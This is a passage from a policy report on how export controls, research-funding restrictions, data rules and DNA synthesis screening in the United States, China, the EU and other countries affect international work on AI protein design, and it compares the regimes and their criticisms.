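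Under American law, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. Permanent residents are exempt. For entry 3A069, the controlled technology is the knowledge needed to develop or produce the instruments. A Chinese doctoral student in Boston can therefore learn to operate the mass spectrometer, but the laboratory may need a licence before sharing the manufacturer's confidential engineering details with the student. EU law has no general equivalent, so a German laboratory would not face this question with its own student.

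### Why openly posted weights escape control

Once a team posts its model weights for anyone to download, American law treats them as published, and export controls no longer apply. Even a military institute on the Entity List can then download them. If the team instead sends the same file to that institute under a confidentiality agreement, the weights are not public, and the team may need a licence because of who the recipient is. It very probably would not need one to send the file to a German university. The fundamental research exclusion can also cover a private transfer if the team plans to publish the weights later.

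Requiring an export licence for published information would achieve little, since everyone already has it, and in the United States a ban on publishing would face constitutional objections. But exempting published information has an awkward effect on managed access, in which a developer gives a model only to users who pass defined checks. Weights that only approved users may have, and may not pass on, do not count as published. A developer who vets users for safety reasons therefore takes on export compliance work that a developer who releases everything avoids. In most cases this work means some checks and no licence, but it still gives a small university group a reason to choose open release.

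### The American attempt to control model weights

BIS first tried to control model weights in January 2025, through the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (the AI Diffusion Rule). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, the new entry, 4E091, covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and licence applications faced a presumption of denial. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* adds that open-weight models were exempt, as were closed models less powerful than the best open ones. The rule would not have affected protein design, since even Evo 2 falls far below the 10^26 threshold.

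In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, the new administration announced that it would not enforce it, but left the text in the regulations. A year later GAO concluded that the rule remained legally in effect, and that the blanket non-enforcement policy was itself a rule that the Commerce Department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury told exporters to keep checking their transactions against the AI Diffusion Rule, since the statute of limitations for violations is five years. A developer who relied on the announcement and exported closed model weights could still be in breach of the regulations.

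BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) ended the confusion on 19 November 2026 by rescinding the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that entry 4E091 is gone. The general rules on destinations, recipients and uses still apply to unpublished weights, but the list no longer has a specific entry for them. The deletion leaves unclear whether weights still count as technology, as they did under the 2025 entry, or as compiled software. The classification matters because technology can be the subject of a deemed export, whereas compiled software cannot.

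The November rule also requires data centres outside the United States that use advanced American chips to get a licence before providing large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Running at 40% of their top speed, that many chips could in principle repeat Evo 2's training in about three months and RoseTTAFold's in about 20 minutes. The rule may hold back large chatbots, but Chinese companies can still rent enough computing power for nearly all protein design.

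### Controls on laboratory equipment

The January 2025 rule on laboratory equipment is more relevant to protein design because it covers machines that produce training data. These include mass spectrometers for whole proteins, as well as advanced flow cytometers, which measure many properties of individual cells. The rule applies to cytometers that have at least 26 detectors or channels, or that are specially designed for spectral analysis.

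BIS reasoned that these instruments produce large, high-quality datasets that countries of concern could use to train AI for military purposes, such as human performance enhancement, brain-machine interfaces, new materials and possibly biological weapons. In its announcement, BIS (2025) referred to evidence that certain countries were actively seeking a military advantage from such techniques, but did not present the evidence.

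BIS expected about 1,170 additional licence applications a year and estimated that they would take about 580 hours in total, or half an hour each. That estimate covers filling in the form, but not the time a laboratory spends classifying its equipment and waiting for a decision, which can matter more to a project with a two-year grant. BIS announced no change to these equipment controls in its summary of the November 2026 rule.

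A control on instruments suits biological models better than a computation threshold does, because the models' abilities depend so heavily on data. But the United States introduced the control alone, outside the Australia Group, which weakens it. Sony of Japan, for instance, also makes spectral flow cytometers, so other governments would have to adopt similar controls to keep the most advanced instruments from a determined buyer. The control also does not cover data already in public archives.

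### China's controls on technology and genetic resources

China regulates technology exports through a catalogue of prohibited technologies, which may not leave the country, and restricted ones, which need a licence. In October 2026 the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 14 of them prohibited and 26 restricted. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports 23 additions in AI, five in biomedicine and 12 in solar power. Until the new catalogue takes effect, companies must register before exporting any of the 40, according to Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies*.

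*商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026), published by the state news agency Xinhua, gives the ministry's explanation of the draft. The biomedical additions concern pathogenic microorganisms, cell and gene therapy, and drugs made from small nucleic acids. Officials did not include protein design in their examples and said the great majority of AI technology would remain free to export. However, Global Times reports that one prohibited item covers the core technology of large AI models trained on key sensitive national data. Regulators could perhaps apply that description to a protein design model trained on protected Chinese genetic data.

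Chinese officials say they want to encourage open-source AI, but their method differs from the American one. The draft catalogue would not cover technology that is already public. A Chinese developer would need a licence to open-source a restricted AI technology, but the authorities would grant it automatically. The table compares the two countries' rules for an AI model that the draft restricts, though most protein design models would probably not be restricted.

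| How a developer shares the model | United States | China, for a restricted AI model under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Public download | No export control once published | Automatic licence for the release; no control on technology already public |
| Private transfer of weights to a foreign partner | Depends on the item, destination, recipient and use, unless the fundamental research exclusion applies | Licence needed; automatic for joint research that uses foreign resources |
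| Use through a website or app, with the weights kept at home | No export of the weights | Not a technology export |

China, like the United States, restricts exports to named recipients. In June 2026 it barred exports of dual-use items to ten American entities. Hsiao (2026) reports in *China places 10 US entities on export control list, restricts dual-use exports* that the ban also forbids anyone else to transfer such items of Chinese origin to them. A European laboratory that passes such items to one of these entities could therefore breach Chinese law, much as it could breach American law by re-exporting an American instrument.

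China has separate rules protecting what it calls human genetic resources, meaning biological samples from its population and the genetic data derived from them. Under regulations in force since 2019, foreign organisations must work with a Chinese partner to collect these samples in China or take them abroad, and the joint project generally needs official approval. A Chinese institution that gives genetic data to a foreign partner must first notify the authorities and supply a copy. Some transfers, including those of genome sequences from more than 500 people, also require a security review.

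China's 2023 implementing rules exclude protein data from the definition of genetic resource information. A foreign team can therefore obtain protein measurements from a Chinese partner more easily than the same patients' gene sequences, though China's general data laws may still apply. Much protein design relies on structures and sequences from bacteria, plants and animals, which these rules do not cover.

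### American limits on foreign partners

Research funders can restrict partnerships without controlling any particular item. In May 2025 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, stopped making new grants that included foreign subawards, the parts of a grant that the main recipient passes to institutions abroad. NIH said it could not track this money well enough. It has since moved to separate awards for foreign partners, linked to the main grant. These give NIH a direct relationship with each partner but require more administration from small laboratories.

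The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's basic research, plans to introduce a stricter rule, *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*, in the 2027 fiscal year. It would bar senior staff on NSF projects from collaborating on the funded work with any organisation on the government's restricted lists, or with its employees. During the grant, they also could not hold a position at such an organisation or accept research support from it. Until now, universities could propose measures to manage the risk of a sensitive partnership, but NSF has concluded that no such measures are sufficient for these partners.

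The Pentagon publishes its own list of foreign institutions. Smith (2026), in *DOW Names 130 Foreign Institutions in Updated Tech Transfer Watch List*, describes it as a warning to American researchers that these institutions pose a risk of unauthorised technology transfer. According to the state-owned China Daily's *Pentagon list threatens US science edge* (2026), the latest version includes some of China's most prominent universities.

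The BIOSECURE provisions, which Congress passed in December 2025 as part of the annual defence act, will bar federal agencies from buying equipment or services from "biotechnology companies of concern", and bar recipients of federal grants from spending the money on them. The equipment covered includes gene sequencers, mass spectrometers and the software that comes with them. The White House budget office has until December 2026 to publish the list of companies. The bans take effect only after further rules are issued, and existing contracts will have a transition period of several years. A protein design team may have to change its sequencing provider and then check that its new measurements are comparable with the old ones.

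### Limits on data

The US Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data, in force since April 2025, restricts access by China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, and by people and companies linked to them. The data it covers include human 'omic data, which are large-scale measurements of genes, gene activity and proteins. The rule applies to genomic data on more than 100 Americans, or other 'omic data on more than 1,000, within a year, even if the data are anonymised.

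The rule applies to commercial arrangements, such as selling or licensing data, hiring a contractor, employing staff or accepting an investment. For example, an American drug company could not let an employee in Shanghai work with protein measurements from 2,000 American patients. The rule generally does not cover unpaid research partnerships or data in unrestricted public archives. Protein designers can therefore keep using the Protein Data Bank and UniProt with partners anywhere.

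Federally funded research is also exempt, but funders have their own restrictions. In April 2025, NIH closed its controlled-access data repositories to institutions in the same six countries. Fierce Biotech's *Trump's new executive order targets gain-of-function research, citing unsupported 'lab leak' theory* lists these countries. A team therefore needs to know who is funding a project to tell which data rule applies.

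Chinese and American data rules both restrict large sets of genetic data from the country's own population, but only the American rule also covers protein data. Researchers running a joint study of patients in both countries might therefore be able to send protein data from China to the United States but not from the United States to China.

Access-and-benefit rules, by contrast, are meant to give countries a share of the value others derive from their plants, animals and microbes. Under the Nagoya Protocol, in force since 2014, users of genetic resources from a country that regulates access need its consent and an agreement on sharing the benefits. The protocol was written with physical samples in mind, and countries disagree about whether it covers sequence data. Some national laws, including Brazil's, also cover genetic information.

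Governments have since created a multilateral system for sequence data. Companies above a certain size that profit from such data are expected to contribute 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue to the Cali Fund, which launched in February 2025. Payment is voluntary, and academic institutions and public databases are not expected to contribute. This system is far easier for protein design than separate agreements, because a single model may learn from sequences collected in almost every country, and nobody could trace one designed protein back to particular organisms. But the fund does not replace national laws, so a company that trains a model on Brazilian sequences may still have obligations in Brazil. The United States is not a party to the underlying biodiversity treaty, although American companies can contribute.

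### The July 2026 policy on high-risk research

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) sets limits on both dangerous experiments and foreign partners. It carries out a May 2025 executive order and replaces the earlier federal policies on dual-use research. Those policies relied largely on lists of pathogens and types of experiment, while the new one can apply to any biological agent, including toxins, if the research could have serious consequences for society.

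The policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more harmful in one of seven ways. These include making it spread more easily, helping it resist treatment or vaccines, and recreating an extinct agent. If a project only has the potential for such a result, an independent federal body must first conclude that it does not meet the definition of banned research. Scientists must state in writing whether their proposals fall into either category. An institution that violates the policy can lose its current funding and be barred from federal life sciences money for up to five years.

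The policy does not prohibit purely computational (in silico) work to build models or software, or even to design new biological agents with them, "unless it involves an entity of concern". If a team proposes to make or modify an agent in the laboratory based on such a design, the ordinary rules apply to that work. The White House science office will also convene a group to monitor developments in AI and biology, but Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* points out that the policy does not ban funding for research that uses AI.

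An entity of concern can be a country, an institution or a person. Federal agencies may not fund life sciences research in a country of concern, or by an institution or individual of concern anywhere outside the United States. The policy defines life sciences to include bioinformatics and the study of proteins, so it clearly covers protein design. Officials had until 17 November 2026 to draw up the lists. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, describes the policy as barring federal money for researchers in China.

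For computational research, the policy mainly restricts partners and does little to control biological risk. A federally funded team designing a harmless industrial enzyme on a computer may work with a French university, but it may not use the grant for research at a university in a country of concern, even if both universities would run the same open model on public data. The policy does not prohibit an American team from designing a potentially dangerous agent on its own, without making it.

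The wording leaves some doubt about what it means to "involve" an entity of concern. For example, an American team might use an open model from a Chinese university without contacting its developers. Downloading a published model probably does not count, because the definition depends on where research takes place and who conducts it. The definition also does not cover a foreign scientist working inside the United States, though the rules on deemed exports might.

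If research abroad could reasonably threaten public health or security, the funding agency must first assess whether the foreign institution's oversight is adequate by American standards. Baer (2026) notes in *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects* that the policy sets no uniform criteria for this assessment and does not specify what evidence is acceptable. A laboratory in Brazil or Kenya may therefore have to satisfy several American agencies with different requirements, in addition to its own regulator.

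Baer also points out that the policy affects privately funded research. An institution that receives any federal funding for life sciences must check all its life sciences research against the policy's definitions and report certain privately funded projects every year. The funding ban does not apply to a foundation grant for protein design at such a university, but the university must still check the project and may have to report it.

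Scientists have given the policy mixed reviews. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear its vague wording will make the rules harder to understand. According to Huxiu's article, Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long called for stricter oversight, thinks the policy could be too lax or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, expects it to discourage infectious disease research in general. Some evidence supports her concern. Of 40 projects the government paused in 2025 under the executive order, about half concerned tuberculosis, and some involved antibodies, which are among the most common products of protein design.

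### Security and lost contact

The security case for these limits is that a government can stop funding a partnership that has gone wrong, but it cannot take back the data, instruments and skills that the partner has already gained. Universities are also badly placed to judge whether a foreign laboratory has military ties, so a published list may be safer and simpler than hundreds of separate judgements. Commercial and strategic competition adds to the pressure for limits. Rostoum (2026) argues in *Allies in Innovation* that the United States and the EU must align their biotechnology policies to prevent China from gaining irreversible dominance, and that each year of fragmentation helps China to catch up or move ahead.

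Critics answer that the limits also reduce the contact that helps laboratories learn safe practices from each other. Joint projects give scientists a reason to compare biosafety procedures, discuss which results they should not publish and call a colleague when something looks wrong. Experts quoted by China Daily warn that the Pentagon list will damage academic ties and impose substantial costs on American research. The newspaper has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but American scientists have long made similar arguments. The July policy also encourages all countries to stop dangerous gain-of-function research, whoever pays for it, but the government will find it harder to promote or observe that change in countries where it funds no research.

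The American rules still allow scientists to talk, meet at conferences, publish together without federal money and exchange safety advice that is already public. But a researcher who could lose five years of funding may avoid even permitted contact, particularly while the lists and definitions remain unclear.

The security argument is convincing for things that a partner cannot get elsewhere, such as unpublished data, advanced instruments and the skills to use them. It is much less convincing for computational work with open models and public data, which the partner already has. Banning that work protects little and removes a channel for discussing safety. Agencies could keep the limits on sensitive transfers and still allow restricted institutions to take part in defined safety exchanges, such as biosafety training, joint testing of safeguards and warnings about accidents. The July policy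 contains no such exception, and the forthcoming agency guidance would be the natural place to define one.

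## DNA synthesis screening rules in different countries

Synthesis screening is the main check when a laboratory orders the DNA to make a designed protein. Governments have a better chance to intervene at this stage than when the design exists only as a text file, which funding bans and export controls do little to control. The United States adopted a stricter screening policy in November 2026 and the EU is negotiating a law, while many countries have no screening rules.

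DNA synthesis screening is older than protein design models. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. In the mid-2000s, private groups wrote screening software for suppliers to use voluntarily. The first US guidance followed in 2010. Suppliers also formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to a common set of checks.

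### How a supplier handles an order

Suppose a university team designs a protein of 120 amino acids as a possible vaccine ingredient. Three DNA letters, called nucleotides, encode each amino acid, so the team orders a gene of at least 360 nucleotides.

The supplier first checks the customer. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) advises suppliers to confirm the name of the contact person, the institution, the address and the contact details for every order, however harmless it looks.

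Software then compares the order with databases of known genetic sequences. It looks for sequences of concern, which a rule or standard identifies as ones that may contribute to the harm a pathogen or toxin causes. American suppliers have mostly followed the US health department's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023). Under this guidance, the software checks both the DNA and the protein it would encode, and flags the order if the closest match in the database is a sequence of concern. Because this comparison can miss newly designed proteins, some suppliers are adding tools meant to predict what a sequence does.

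The software can flag a legitimate order. It may well flag the vaccine team's order, because the designed protein imitates part of a virus. An employee of the supplier then reviews the match and may find it harmless, for instance if dangerous and ordinary bacteria share the gene. If the concern remains, the supplier checks that the customer has a legitimate use for the sequence. It might ask what the experiment is for and whether the university's biosafety officer knows about it.

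The supplier then ships the DNA or refuses the order, and it may report refusals to the authorities. It also keeps records so that investigators can find out who bought a sequence.

Each step involves judgement, so two careful suppliers can reach different decisions on the same order. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) found in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that suppliers and regulators use different lists of dangerous sequences, different minimum lengths and different rules for when to investigate further. As a result, one partner in an honest international team can receive a gene within days while a partner in another country answers questions about it for weeks. A refusal by one supplier also gives limited protection if others would accept the order.

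### The 2024 framework

In April 2024, the White House science office (OSTP) issued the Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, the first American screening rule tied to federal funding. *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the health department's preparedness arm, describes the framework as a condition of federal funding for life sciences research. Funded scientists could buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from suppliers that followed it. The framework applied to commercial suppliers and to cloud laboratories and university facilities that make DNA for others.

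The framework relied on suppliers to certify their own compliance. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a supplier had to renew its statement of compliance each January and promise to tell funded customers within 72 hours if it stopped complying. The government did not test whether the supplier's software flagged the orders it should.

*A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* sets out the planned timetable. From April 2025, suppliers would screen sequences of at least 200 nucleotides for genes from listed pathogens and toxins. From October 2026, the minimum would fall to 50 nucleotides, and screening would extend to any sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity, whatever organism it came from.

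The lower minimum matters for protein design because some designed proteins that bind to a target have fewer than 66 amino acids, the most that 200 nucleotides can encode. Fifty nucleotides encode at most 16 amino acids, so the gene for almost any designed protein exceeds the new minimum.

The framework never became established practice. It originated in Executive Order 14110, and its standing became uncertain when that order was revoked. Executive Order 14292 of May 2025 required officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline by 15 months. The same order also led to the July 2026 policy on high-risk research.

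### What the November 2026 policy requires

The White House issued the replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6), on 5 November 2026. It applies to anyone who receives federal life sciences funding, directly or as a subrecipient, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group in Washington. These recipients must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". Companies and private laboratories without this funding may buy from any supplier.

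To qualify, a supplier must:

- send orders of 50 or more nucleotides to a screener, a piece of software or a service, that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
- verify who its customers are;
- report flagged orders to federal authorities;
- keep its screening records and its exchanges with customers for at least eight years.

*National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, by the research compliance training company CITI Program, states that suppliers, equipment makers and outside vendors can meet screening requirements jointly. A small supplier can therefore hire a verified screening service instead of building its own. The health department, working with the agriculture department, will publish a list of Adherent Suppliers, so a university purchasing office will only have to look up a supplier's name.

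Government verification is the main advance on the 2024 framework. NIST will set the screening standards and test both screeners and suppliers, including with realistic trial orders. Drawing on coverage in *Science*, 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

The policy also goes further on benchtop synthesizers than the 2024 framework, which dealt with their sale. The machines must now block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, although NIST can approve conditions for limited offline use. This rule covers only new machines. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange older ones but does not require it, so unscreened machines will remain in laboratories for years.

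An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy also ties compliance to payment decisions under the False Claims Act, so a university that claims grant money while knowingly ignoring the purchasing rule could face a fraud case and owe up to three times the government's losses. These penalties are severe for what may be a single order worth a few hundred dollars, and most universities will probably block purchases from unlisted suppliers in response.

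The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days and will be fully in force around 11 October 2027. Until then, the relevant parts of the 2023 guidance remain in place as voluntary advice.

### Foreign suppliers and foreign partners

NSTM-6 applies to the buyer, so its effect on a foreign supplier depends on whether that supplier wants to sell to federally funded scientists. Neither NTI nor CITI Program mentions a requirement that Adherent Suppliers be American. A German supplier could probably join the list if it used a verified screener and accepted the same duties as an American one.

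Some of those duties would be awkward for the German supplier. Verified screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. If the supplier used one screener for all its orders, information about a French customer's order could reach American authorities, and European data protection law restricts such transfers. The supplier might have to run separate systems for American and European customers and lose much of the saving from a single set of checks.

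It is less clear whether the policy applies to foreign research partners. Both accounts of the policy say that it covers subrecipients, and neither mentions an exception for those abroad. Read literally, this would require a British university using part of an American grant to buy the project's DNA from an Adherent Supplier. The requirement would also apply if the university received a separate award, as the National Institutes of Health now prefers, because it would then be a direct recipient. However, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University says the policy takes effect only within the United States. She may have been talking about the reach of American law in general, since the United States can attach conditions to funding spent abroad without claiming to regulate foreign territory.

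Funding agencies will have to resolve this in their grant terms. An American university that passes money to a foreign partner may be held responsible for what the partner buys. If the partner's country has no Adherent Supplier nearby, the partner may also have to import DNA that it could have bought locally, with customs delays and higher costs. A foreign partner can avoid the risk by using a listed supplier for the whole project, but the list will not exist until the government has verified the first screeners and suppliers.

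### Criticism of the policy

Specialists have mostly welcomed NSTM-6 but criticised its limits. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said it would make DNA harder to misuse, but found some key terms vague and questioned whether a fixed minimum length covers enough of the risk. He also expects university biosafety officers to face a heavy workload.

NIST's budget is a more immediate problem. The policy requires the agency to write standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, verify screeners and test suppliers, all in under a year. But these duties are "subject to the availability of funding", and Endy doubts that the money is assured. If NIST falls behind, funded researchers could be required to buy from certified suppliers when few suppliers are certified. The government would then have to delay the rule or accept a shortage.

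Gronvall objects more broadly that scientists can alter organisms in many ways without ordering new DNA, and she regards screening as only one of several measures, alongside vaccine research and hospital preparedness. Her objection is fair for biology as a whole but applies less to protein design, because a newly designed protein has no natural source and someone has to synthesize its gene.

The quality of screening is also in doubt. Zakaria and colleagues describe a test in which 36 of 38 suppliers, including 12 of the 13 consortium members tested, filled orders from a fictitious organisation that should have prompted questions. A supplier's promise to follow an industry standard is therefore weak evidence that it screens well. The result also strengthens the case for the government testing that NSTM-6 introduces.

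The burden on honest researchers is harder to establish. Zakaria and colleagues cite studies for Britain and the EU which conclude that screening is worth its cost, even after allowing for the concerns of suppliers and researchers. Those conclusions depend partly on how much harm screening might prevent, which nobody can estimate with much confidence for events as rare as a deliberate epidemic. Screening also delays some researchers more than others. A team designing an industrial enzyme may never notice the checks, while a team designing vaccines against dangerous viruses might have to justify almost every order.

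### Bills to cover buyers without federal funds

*A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place without federal funding. NSTM-6 does not cover the buyers in that quarter, or anyone who wants DNA for a harmful purpose and has no federal grant to lose. Its text says that officials should implement it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but it provides no means of doing so.

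Executive Order 14292 called for screening that extends beyond federally funded research, but the White House can attach conditions to grants far more easily than it can regulate private sales. It needs legislation from Congress to regulate the whole market.

Two bipartisan bills in the US Congress would set rules for DNA synthesis screening. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, in January 2026. According to *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, the bill would require every supplier that sells to US customers to screen orders. It would also set up audits and trial orders to check that screening works, and have the government review its biosecurity powers to simplify oversight. The House bill is H.R. 10197.

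NTI wants Congress to merge the two. In its preferred version, the duty would cover every supplier, reseller and benchtop manufacturer, for sales to both American and foreign customers, whether or not the buyer receives federal money. A Kenyan university buying from an American supplier would therefore receive the same screening as an American university, even if neither the Kenyan university nor its government had adopted any rule. The Commerce Department would issue binding rules within a year, and NIST would test screeners, including on sequences designed by AI.

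The bills have unusual support from the industry they would regulate. In June 2026, leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping. FAI, a think tank, helped to organise the letter. Its *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among the other signatories, along with Nobel laureates and security specialists. Suppliers that already screen have a commercial reason to sign, because a universal rule would impose the same costs on competitors that don't.

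Mehta and Hopkins (2026) warn in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that large suppliers can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones and could benefit from rules that keep newcomers out. They recommend a competitive market in outside screening services, with public NIST standards, so small suppliers can comply cheaply.

Congress is unlikely to pass a screening law before its current term ends in early January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse. NTI is aiming for a law early in the next Congress, where sponsors would have to reintroduce their bills. Until a law passes, a later administration could revise or withdraw NSTM-6 without a vote in Congress, as happened to the order behind the 2024 framework.

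### The EU, Britain, New Zealand and China

The EU's proposed Biotech Act would directly require all businesses that make or sell synthetic nucleic acids in the EU to screen orders and report suspicious transactions, whoever their customers are. Benchtop machines would need built-in screening. National authorities would audit suppliers, concentrating on those that pose the most risk, and could fine those that break the rules. The proposal is still before the European Parliament and the Council. Mehta and Hopkins expect it to be adopted in 2027, so NSTM-6 may be in full force before suppliers have to comply with the European law.

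A single EU law would help international teams by setting the same basic duties in all 27 countries. Practice could still vary because each member state would enforce the law itself, and a supplier in a country with few inspectors might face much less scrutiny than one in a country with many.

The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*, published in October 2024, addresses everyone who supplies or uses synthetic DNA in the country. It recommends checking customers and sequences, with closer examination of riskier orders, and also covers benchtop DNA synthesizers. Compliance is voluntary, and Britain has no equivalent of the American funding condition. However, a British supplier that ignores the guidance may lose customers in the United States.

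New Zealand included screening in its Gene Technology Bill, a wider reform of the law on genetic modification. The bill would create a system for approving and overseeing suppliers and would make non-compliance an offence. Regulators would later set the detailed rules on sequences, customers and benchtop machines. Mehta and Hopkins report that the bill has stalled because of its provisions on genetically modified organisms, which are much more controversial than screening. A narrower bill might have passed more easily, but a small country's parliament may not have made time for a bill on screening alone.

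According to Mehta and Hopkins, China is the largest market without national screening guidance, but some of its biggest suppliers, including BGI and Tsingke Biotech, belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and say they screen. Mehta and Hopkins suggest that countries adopt screening partly because their officials belong to informal networks with American officials, which would explain why New Zealand has acted and China and India have not. This explanation is plausible but rests on only a handful of countries. Law360's summary of China's October 2026 export changes does not mention synthetic DNA.

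Export controls apply alongside all these rules, so an order can pass screening and still need a licence. Export control depends on whether an item is listed and where it is going, whereas screening is meant to assess whether the customer has a good reason to want the sequence. Mehta and Hopkins warn that suppliers may have to deal with two sets of rules that do not fit together.

The table compares the five systems as they stood in early December 2026.

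| | Legal force | Who is bound | Minimum length | Customer checks | Imports and exports | Benchtop machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (NSTM-6) | Condition of federal funding, in full force from October 2027 | Recipients and subrecipients of life sciences funds; suppliers that want to sell to them | 50 nucleotides | Required | Funded buyers must use listed suppliers, apparently for imports too; separate export controls | New machines must refuse unauthorised jobs |
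| EU (proposed Biotech Act) | None yet; binding if adopted, expected in 2027 | All who make or sell synthetic nucleic acids in the EU | Not final until adoption | Reports of suspicious transactions required | Would cover imports sold in the EU; separate export controls | Built-in screening required |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance | Nobody; addressed to all suppliers and users | 50 nucleotides, as advice | Recommended | Separate export controls | Included in the guidance |
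| New Zealand (Gene Technology Bill) | None yet; bill stalled | Suppliers, once regulators approve them | Left to regulations | Left to regulations | Separate export controls | Left to regulations |
| China | No national screening rule | Nobody; some suppliers follow the consortium's standard | None | Company policy | Separate export controls | No screening rule |

The American and European approaches would complement each other. NSTM-6 applies to federally funded purchases, possibly including those made in other countries, but does not cover private buyers in the United States. The Biotech Act would cover private buyers inside the EU but would not control what a European scientist does with a grant abroad. A supplier that serves both markets would have to comply with both sets of rules. Its costs will depend heavily on whether the EU accepts screeners that NIST has verified, which is a matter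 for technical standards bodies.

### Can the American market spread screening?

Mehta and Hopkins argue that the United States can spread screening around the world without a treaty. American buyers account for about 30–40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, and a foreign supplier that wants their business must screen, whatever its own government requires. Once it has paid for the software and trained its staff, it may find it simpler to check everyone than to run a separate process for Americans. By this argument, American rules could reduce the risk from roughly half of the world's orders. Rival governments also would not need to share information about suspicious customers, because each supplier would screen to stay in the market.

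The behaviour of Chinese suppliers gives this argument some support. BGI and Tsingke Biotech have joined an industry consortium led by American companies, although no Chinese rule requires them to. But BGI joined years before the United States attached screening conditions to its grants, so a wish to be seen as a reputable international supplier may explain its decision better than NSTM-6 or the 2024 framework.

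The estimate of half the world's orders also assumes a rule for the whole American market. Mehta and Hopkins published their article a month before NSTM-6, which covers only federally funded buyers. Drug companies and their research and manufacturing contractors are among the largest buyers, and many take no federal research money. If, for illustration, federally funded buyers made half of American purchases, NSTM-6 would directly cover 15–20% of the world market. It would reach further only if suppliers chose to screen their other customers too.

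NTI points out that nothing in the policy requires suppliers to screen orders from private customers. A supplier with both funded and private customers might screen all orders for convenience, but one that serves only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Without it, the supplier can charge less and deliver faster than competitors that screen. According to the policy's preamble, responsible companies have had to compete with others that skip safeguards.

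The same problem exists between countries, on a larger scale. Zakaria and colleagues cite data from IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation in Geneva, showing that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have screening arrangements that outsiders can identify. This count understates how much screening takes place, because some suppliers screen without saying so publicly, and the consortium has estimated that its members hold about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. Market pressure works best on the large international suppliers, which are also the most likely to be screening already. It is weakest on small local suppliers, which make up most of the remaining gap.

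Many of these small suppliers don't object to screening. IBBIS interviewed researchers in 15 African countries, who reported that their suppliers did little or no screening, mainly because few of their governments have clear rules on DNA synthesis. Cost and a lack of expertise are further obstacles. Such a supplier may be unable to get an American certificate, which requires verified software, customer checks and eight years of records, and would gain little from it if few of its customers hold American grants.

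Zakaria and colleagues therefore recommend that suppliers start with basic sequence screening and simple identity checks, then add stricter checks as their capacity grows. They fear that suppliers outside the richer countries will give up if governments make the most advanced practices a condition of entry. Under NSTM-6, by contrast, a supplier either qualifies for the list or does not. A strict test makes sense for suppliers to American laboratories, but a small supplier gets no credit for partial improvement.

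Free tools could help close the gap. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes one, the Common Mechanism, which offers suppliers a basic screening method they can use anywhere. IBBIS hosts it in Switzerland so that suppliers do not see it as serving any one government. The paper calls the American funding condition a strong incentive but concludes that suppliers elsewhere would need additional ones. Other research funders could provide these by attaching the same condition to their grants, which would reach buyers in countries where American funding pays for little of the DNA.

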